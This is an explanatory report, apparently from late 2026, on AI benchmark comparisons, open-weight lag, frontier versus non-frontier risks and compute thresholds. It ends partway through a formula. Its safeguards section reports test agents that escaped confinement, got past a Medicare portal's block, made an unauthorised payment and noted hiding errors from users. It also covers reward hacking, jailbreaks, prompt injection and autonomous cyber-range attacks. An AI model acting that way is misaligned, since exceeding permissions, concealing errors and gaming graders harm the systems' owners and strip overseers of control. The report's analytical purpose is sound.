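The UK AI Security Institute saw similar growth on its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40 per cent. The institute also applied METR's method to cybersecurity tasks and found that the horizon was doubling about every eight months.

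The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of scores. A model therefore gains more from a good score on a hard benchmark than from the same score on an easy one, and Epoch can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 173.4, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 169.8.

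The frontier rose by 23.4 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, or about 1.6 points a month. At that pace, Fable's lead of 3.6 points over Carbon equals a little more than two months of progress. The gap between the leading companies is therefore much smaller than the frontier's gain from 2025 to late 2026.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes another composite, its Intelligence Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65. The model gets that score at its maximum effort setting and 62 at high effort. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported that, on the same index, DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked near the top of the open-weight models and level with some closed models that cost far more per task.

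### How one model can score both 70 and 100 per cent

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 100 per cent with what the foundation calls a Provider Adapter. The model was the same in both cases, but the adapter software around it let it remember more.

A game on ARC-AGI-3 is a long series of separate requests. In each one, the harness sends the model the current state of the game, the model reasons and picks an action, and the harness returns the result. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model wrote down, so the model may have to work out the same rules again several moves later. The adapter uses two features that OpenAI offers its customers. One preserves the hidden reasoning between requests. The other, called compaction, condenses the older parts of a long session so they still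 fit in the model's working memory.

ARC Prize published a full breakdown for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, which showed the same jump. The foundation ran it at six levels of reasoning effort (costs to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
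| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the standard harness, reasoning effort makes a big difference, although the model oddly did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all. With the adapter, effort hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that the adapter with no reasoning beats the standard harness at maximum reasoning by 34 points. The better runs were also cheaper. A model that is better at the game needs fewer moves, and each move is a paid request, which probably explains why maximum effort cost about half as much as no reasoning on the standard harness. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the adapter used 49 per cent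 fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI and the foundation had already argued about this. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol with the two features switched on, and argues that a benchmark always measures the set-up along with the model. The foundation replied that only a standard set-up without provider-specific settings allows a fair comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both were right, because the standard harness measures how well models perform under the same restrictions, while the adapter is closer to what a paying customer can get from the model. The foundation now reports results from both.

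Comparing one kind of score with the other can exaggerate progress. After GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent, achieved with the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, achieved on the standard harness. TNW admitted that its own coverage had done this. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

The apparent gap between the leading models also depends on the harness. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all score between 97 and 100 per cent. On the standard harness, Argon drops to 49.8 per cent, according to Faisal, while Fable 5.2 scores near 80.

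Tools can also raise a score. In a third set-up, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would move. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help. AISI found a similar effect on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real open-source software. In late 2024, outside developers' best harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent over the best model with a minimal harness. A new model with a minimal harness did not match the previous generation's best agent. The difference had shrunk by 2025, though the institute could not tell whether harnesses had become less important or the test had become too easy.

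Differences in inference compute may help explain a discrepancy between two FrontierMath results for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems. Epoch tested the version released the following April and got about 10 per cent. Epoch's possible explanations included OpenAI's use of a larger inference budget, a stronger harness and a different selection of problems. Reports of FrontierMath scores should therefore include the date, set-up and inference budget.

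### How many months a lead lasts

Gaps in points are hard to compare across tests, so researchers often measure the lag in time. They pick a score and count the months between when a frontier model first reached it and when an open-weight model did.

ARC-AGI-2 provides a recent example:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 became the first commercial model to pass 60 per cent on 5 February 2026, when it scored 68.8.
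2. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 60.4 per cent on 16 July 2026, according to ARC Prize.
3. The lag at the 60 per cent mark was 161 days, or a little over five months.

The estimated lag changes if the threshold is Opus 4.6's actual score of 68.8 per cent instead of 60 per cent. Kimi K3 passed 60 per cent but did not reach 68.8. DeepSeek first exceeded 68.8 per cent on 10 September, when V4.1 Flash scored 72.9. By that measure, the company was just over seven months behind.

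Both figures fall within the range in AISI's report, which used outside data to put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. AISI also found that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. Epoch's estimates also fell, from about a year in late 2024 to an average of about three months on its composite index in October 2025. Epoch's later figure of seven months is for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test that measures something different from an average over many benchmarks, so it does not necessarily mean that open-weight models fell further behind.

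When the frontier moves fast, a model can be only a few months behind the leaders and still score far lower. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. On 17 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8 per cent, so DeepSeek was at least three months behind at that level. GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent more than six weeks earlier.

Researchers can also only calculate a completed lag for scores that the follower has already reached. Nobody knows yet, for example, how long an open-weight model will take to match Fable 5.2 on the standard harness. Averages of completed lags leave out the scores that take longest to match, so they can make the lead look shorter than it is. Researchers also measure the lag from a model's release, although the company may have been using the model internally for months.

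### How capability spreads to other models

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that, for language models, this amount had halved about every eight months. If that trend continues, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take an eighth as much in two years, or about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One such improvement is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token.

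Algorithmic progress makes it cheaper to match older frontier models, but it does not by itself let followers catch up with the leading developers, who can use the same methods with far more computing power. Followers narrow the gap when they learn methods that the leaders already use, as many did after DeepSeek published how it had trained R1 to reason.

Better data can make a small model stronger too. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a programming model with only 1.3 billion parameters, on carefully filtered code and on textbook-style lessons that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote. Phi-1 solved 50.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, roughly matching GPT-3.5. But it could do little besides write short programs in Python. A developer can catch up on one skill by selecting data for it and still be far behind on others.

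Phi-1's lessons were also a form of distillation, because a stronger model had written them. Distillation can transfer a lot of a model's ability, as DeepSeek's small reasoning models showed, but not necessarily all of it. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had mainly picked up its confident style. They had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

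Frontier developers try to limit distillation by outsiders. Hiding a model's full chain of thought helps, since the intermediate steps are valuable training material. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If followers depend heavily on distillation, blocking it effectively would lengthen the lag, but it is hard to say by how much because they also do their own research.

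A team that cares about only one test can also build a system specially for it. In the foundation's 2026 competition, the winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 for the previous year's winner. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the system ran on open-source AI without internet access. The winner on ARC-AGI-3, from a group called Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. An earlier Tufa Labs entry, which won a mid-year prize, used a small open-source language model that turned each game into a programming problem and solved it by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize.

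That 72.56 per cent is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The competition used different games, and Tufa Labs designed its system for this kind of task, while the standard harness deliberately gives a general model very little help. Faisal reports an even more extreme case, in which a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69 per cent on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is close to what Opus 4.5, the best commercial model, had scored on another set of puzzles a year earlier. The result does not suggest that the small model could replace Opus 4.5 at programming or office work, but it shows that a specialised system can score well on one benchmark long before general ability spreads.

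### What benchmark lags miss

Most benchmark scores are averages over separate tasks, while a long job can fail because of one mistake. OSWorld 2.1 tests how well a model operates ordinary software through a screen. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 scores 89 per cent on it when partly finished tasks earn credit, but 55 per cent when only complete success counts. If a trailing model matched only the higher score, users could still find it much less dependable than Fable 5.2.

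Benchmarks of long tasks sometimes reverse the usual ranking. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The test's maker, Andon Labs, found that Fable 5.2 did poorly. The model placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40 per cent more for its stock and had trouble with memory. It also treated supplier failures and customer complaints as tricks to test it. Some of this was reasonable, since the model recognised the benchmark, so the result may reflect the artificial setting as much as business sense. Even so, a model that ranks first on a composite index can do poorly on a long task.

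Test scores can also hide how well a model follows a user's intentions. GPT-6.2 Astra has the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but the user reactions collected in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) are mostly negative. Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. His evidence is users' opinions, not a controlled test, but the ARC-AGI-3 games don't measure this ability because they involve no user.

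Open-weight models can match an older frontier model on knowledge and puzzles but still be easier to trick. The security firm Gray Swan tested how well models resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Open models were generally more vulnerable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that attacks succeeded in 94.3 per cent of cases against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3 per cent against Gemini 4 Argon.

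Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, or exploiting gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 per cent of cases. Several open-weight models were among the worst, but two closed models did worse still, with 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 89.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a few points from the frontier and ahead of every open-weight model in the table above. A buyer who looked only at that reasoning score would miss how often the model reward hacks.

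## Which risks depend on a model being at the frontier?

Autonomous attacks on well-secured computer networks need a frontier model, though probably only for the months it takes other models to catch up. Much weaker models already cause biased hiring decisions, leaked personal data, sexual deepfakes and harm to users of companion chatbots, so these risks do not depend on a model being at the frontier. Help with biological weapons is harder to classify. The largest laboratory trial so far, which tested models from mid-2025, found at most a modest effect.

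### The 2023 argument for treating frontier models separately

Many AI rules apply to the setting in which an organisation uses a model, such as policing or a power grid. Anderljung and colleagues supported such rules but argued that they would miss some of the most severe risks from frontier models, for three reasons:

1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved abruptly. Nobody can test everything a general model might do, and users discover more after release through fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools.
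2. Developers cannot reliably make a released model safe. They train it to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. Whether a request is harmful may also depend on facts the developer cannot see, since the same skill produces advertising copy and propaganda.
3. Capabilities spread quickly. Training a leading model costs a fortune, but running one is cheap, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. Developers publish weights, thieves can steal them, and competitors reproduce results.

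These problems make one another worse. A developer that overlooks a dangerous skill cannot design a safeguard against it, and criminals may have a copy of the model by the time anyone discovers the skill. Anderljung et al. therefore wanted oversight to begin during development, before anyone knows who the users will be.

### Hacking ability grew faster than the testers expected

Researchers have disputed whether skills appear suddenly. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A model's success rate on a long attack can jump when its skill improves only a little, because small gains in reliability compound over many steps. Such a jump can still be dangerous, since the harm from an attack depends mainly on whether it succeeds.

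The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, completed it in April 2026. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. GPT-5.5 later completed the same range in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

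AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did on its first attempt, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted chain of weaknesses that leads to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its three separately managed parts, for the company's offices, its administrators and its researchers. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The model started on a computer with standard security tools but had no login for the company's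 systems. AISI asked it to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account and gave it no other guidance.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the run counts and an unrelated infrastructure fault that cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of original security research on its earlier ranges.

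The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system watched for the attack or responded to it.
- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
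- An error in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach internal systems directly, without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world.

Because of the router error, the test provides little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. The error matters less for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and presumably had the same advantage, but still failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, but even that would be a large change from a predecessor that never succeeded.

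Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results.

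A separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, helps to explain how one model generation could make so much difference. In tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100 per cent of the time at simulated network attacks, compared with 94 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In finding and exploiting software flaws, the figures were 100 and 85 per cent. On Schaeffer's argument, gaps of this size can decide the outcome of a long attack. But the two models scored almost the same in evasion, at 52 and 51 per cent, so the absence of human defenders in Zero Energy may have mattered a great deal. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

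The episode partly supports the claim about unexpected capabilities, since AISI's experts misjudged how soon a model would solve the range. But Anderljung's group had feared that a dangerous skill might stay hidden until after release, and in this case OpenAI's own tests gave some warning. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk.

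### Safeguards and agents that exceeded their instructions

Safeguards have improved since 2023 but are still not reliable. In December 2025 AISI reported that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find universal jailbreaks, general methods of getting past a model's safety rules, had grown from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

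GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Path to Astra*. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts across conversations and applies stricter limits to risky ones. Still, it shows why a refusal rate above 90 per cent is not enough protection by itself when a model can break into a company's network.

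People can trick weaker models too, but they gain less by it. A failed safeguard therefore does more harm in a more capable model, even when the added capability also makes the safeguard stronger.

Anderljung's group wrote mainly about people misusing a released model. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI agents that nobody had asked to do harm, running on models the company was still training or testing. In the best-known incident, which became public in July, an agent escaped from a confined security test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models (Scientific American, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it weeks later (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*).

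OpenAI then reviewed its records and found other cases. On 18 June, during an internal evaluation, an agent looking for figures on public medicine spending in Australia went to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. These contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

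OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox for security reports (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why (Jose and Thomas (2026), *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

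By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one agent that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make a payment that the testers had not authorised. Both agents expressed doubts in their written reasoning about whether the action was permitted or ethical, but went ahead. During its development, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote itself hidden notes about concealing errors from users.

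Skill matters in these cases, because a less able agent could not have got around the Medicare portal's block. The tendency to keep going, however, seems to come from training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that automated graders had rewarded successful cheating, which makes a model more likely to cheat again. In the hospital data case, OpenAI found that its grader had marked some of the agent's answers as correct. Reward hacking also does not seem to depend simply on capability, since GPT-6.2 Astra did it far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's tests.

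Nobody can calculate a rate from the 19 cases because OpenAI has not said how many runs it searched. The concentration in May and June may reflect where the company looked as well as how its models behaved. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* pointed out that the reporting process is internal and voluntary. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems.

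The incidents also suggest that a model can be risky before a company releases it. OpenAI has since blocked its models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring. In September it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

### How long a dangerous capability stays at the frontier

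Anderljung estimated that in 2023 competitors commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years. Leaks spread models faster than this. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

The delay is now shorter for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks that test individual skills. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI is less confident in this longer lag because it had fewer ranges than short tasks.

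The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testers, who got V4-Pro to do tasks it had refused by asking again a few times. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot ban users or add monitoring.

If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because AISI measured the lag before any open model had matched the large gains of April 2026. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks comparable open-weight models may appear in 2027.

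A dangerous capability therefore starts as a frontier risk but soon stops being one. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A rule that covered only the current leading models would miss the capability in other models just as more people gained access to it. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* similarly calls "frontier AI" a helpful term for the most advanced models but warns against governing only those models.

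### A laboratory trial with modest results

A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so a capable agent can carry out every step. Making a biological weapon also requires practical laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and a biology test score does not measure how much a model helps with these.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' automated safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known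 genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks at the core of the procedure, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). This difference of one person is not evidence that access helped or hindered.

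Other measures suggested a small benefit. Of the model users, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Model users also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have done anything from slightly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

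The trial was weaker than its size suggests because so few participants completed the core tasks. With completion rates that low, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group to complete the tasks.

The participants' experience suggests that the models helped so little because they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. According to the government's release on AISI's trends report, however, AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. Both findings could be true, since Hong's control group also had search engines and videos, and a novice with a model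 may do much better than a novice with nothing.

The trial cannot show what the models of late 2026 would do. Participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Later models make fewer mistakes and can use specialised software, and people have become better at working with them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of frontier risk. The result also does not cover people with scientific training, who could recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. However, the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain. Later models could still raise the risk, but test scores alone are poor evidence of how much.

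### Harms that older and smaller models can cause

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington tested how language models rank CVs, changing the names to suggest different races and genders. They used three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, far from the frontier. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the comparisons by race, and women's names in only 11 per cent of those by gender. An employer could run such a model on one ordinary graphics card and use it to reject thousands of applicants. The harm depends on how many employers use the tool, how much weight they give its rankings and whether applicants can appeal.

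Better models make some kinds of error less common. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Newer models invent sources less often. But people may check a dependable model less carefully and give it more important work, so the number of harmful errors can rise even while the error rate falls.

Privacy leaks also predate today's leading models. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2's training data, including some people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. They found that larger models memorised more, so this risk grows somewhat with size. An organisation can also leak confidential files through a model of any size by connecting the model to them and letting people who shouldn't see the files ask it questions.

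Making sexual deepfakes requires even less general ability. In 2019, a year before GPT-3, the security company Deeptrace found nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and classified 96 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography. Better image and video models have since made deepfakes more realistic and easier to produce, but a specialised model running on a home computer is enough to hurt someone. Such a model may have no language or mathematical ability, so tests of frontier language models would not identify it as dangerous.

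Much of the risk from companion chatbots comes from the product's design and the user's age and state of mind. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots. A chatbot does not have to be good at mathematics or programming for users to become attached to it. Frontier developers can cause related problems without any gain in capability. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI had given more weight to users' ratings in training, and the change in tone reached hundreds of millions of people because ChatGPT was so widely used.

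### When many organisations rely on one model

Some failures become serious only because many organisations share a model. Researchers call such sharing algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and can all lose it to the same disease. Bommasani and Liang describe the same problem when they warn that a bad foundation endangers everything built on it.

Suppose that five employers each use software that rejects 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If the programs' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same suitable person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five employers use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten. An employer that audits only its own decisions will find a 10 per cent error rate in both cases, so it will not notice that the same applicants are being rejected by all five.

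Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that monoculture can also hurt employers. Even if an algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each employer separately, employers can make better hires overall if they do not all use it. When they rank applicants differently, a good candidate whom one employer overlooks has a chance with the next.

Choosing different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

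A popular older model can cause correlated failure, so this risk does not depend on a model being at the frontier. But if the best models increasingly fail on the same questions, the remaining failures may become more widely shared as the frontier advances. A second supplier still protects an organisation against an outage, which is one reason financial regulators have warned banks about depending on a few providers.

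### Does the word "frontier" distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the term "frontier AI". Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for people to reject it, in part because it draws attention away from harms that already exist. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) notes that the idea of a frontier helped to justify land grabs and exploitation in American history, and warns that it could excuse similar behaviour by AI companies.

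Critics also distrusted the people who promoted the term. Jack Stilgoe, who studies responsible innovation and took part in Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary (Nerlich, 2023). His complaint about influence has some merit, since employees of leading AI companies helped to write several of the early definitions. His claim about imaginary risks is harder to defend now that an AI agent has broken into a government health portal and two models have taken over a hardened test network.

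*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) develops the objection by describing a world in which "AI safety" refers only to future catastrophes. In that world, funders automatically give low priority to research on present harms, governments do not consult experts on those harms, and companies can talk about safety while resisting rules that would affect their current products.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risks from AI became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about catastrophe displaces an individual's concern about current harms. It does not show whether a focus on catastrophe diverts research money, staff or parliamentary time, which are limited. The same review cites Domínguez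 Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms less visible.

Talk of two opposing camps also exaggerates the conflict. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) points out that "near-term" is a poor name for bias and inequality, which will persist for the foreseeable future. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends thinking ahead about AI systems, provided people can reasonably foresee them from current technology and society. Hacking by frontier models now easily meets that condition.

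The most useful reply to the critics is that different harms need different remedies. Anderljung's group wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems and that frontier rules should complement those efforts. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), writing about present harms, similarly argued that a chatbot for children and an algorithm that sets prices need different rules. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on a cyber range can help protect companies from attacks that use the model, but job applicants whom a small model has unfairly rejected need a different remedy, such as an audit of the employer's software.

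This reply works only if governments actually pursue both kinds of remedy. If they test frontier models and put off rules on hiring software, the critics' complaint is justified, whatever the frontier researchers intended. The word "frontier" can encourage that mistake when people use it as a synonym for "risky", because the risks grow for different reasons:

| Risk | Does it rise with capability? | Does it rise with the number of users? | How does the use made of the model matter? |
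|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyberattacks | Strongly | Yes, but one skilled attacker can be enough | Tools and network access make attacks possible |
| Help with biological weapons | Probably; mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most | Yes, but a few malicious users can be enough | The user also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill |
| Agents exceeding their instructions | Skill raises the possible damage; training shapes the tendency | Yes, with the number of tasks agents run | Internet access and weak monitoring raise the risk |
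| Wrong or biased decisions | Often falls, though bias can remain and people may check less | Yes | Matters most in hiring, credit, medicine and law |
| Leaks of personal data | Somewhat, because larger models memorise more | Yes | Access to confidential files creates further leaks |
| Sexual deepfakes | Little; specialised tools are enough | Yes | The harm lies in this use |
| Harm to users of companion chatbots | Little | Strongly | Design and the user's age and vulnerability matter most |
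| Correlated failure | Possibly, because stronger models share more errors | Strongly, with the number of organisations sharing a model | Worse where people have no alternative or appeal |

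## Can training compute show which models are at the frontier?

Training compute shows roughly which companies could build a frontier model, but it no longer shows reliably which models are at the frontier. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a common legal threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Regulators still count compute because they can do so before a model exists to be tested. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity instead, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute count misses, but it hardly changes when reinforcement learning makes a model more capable.

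### How to count the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

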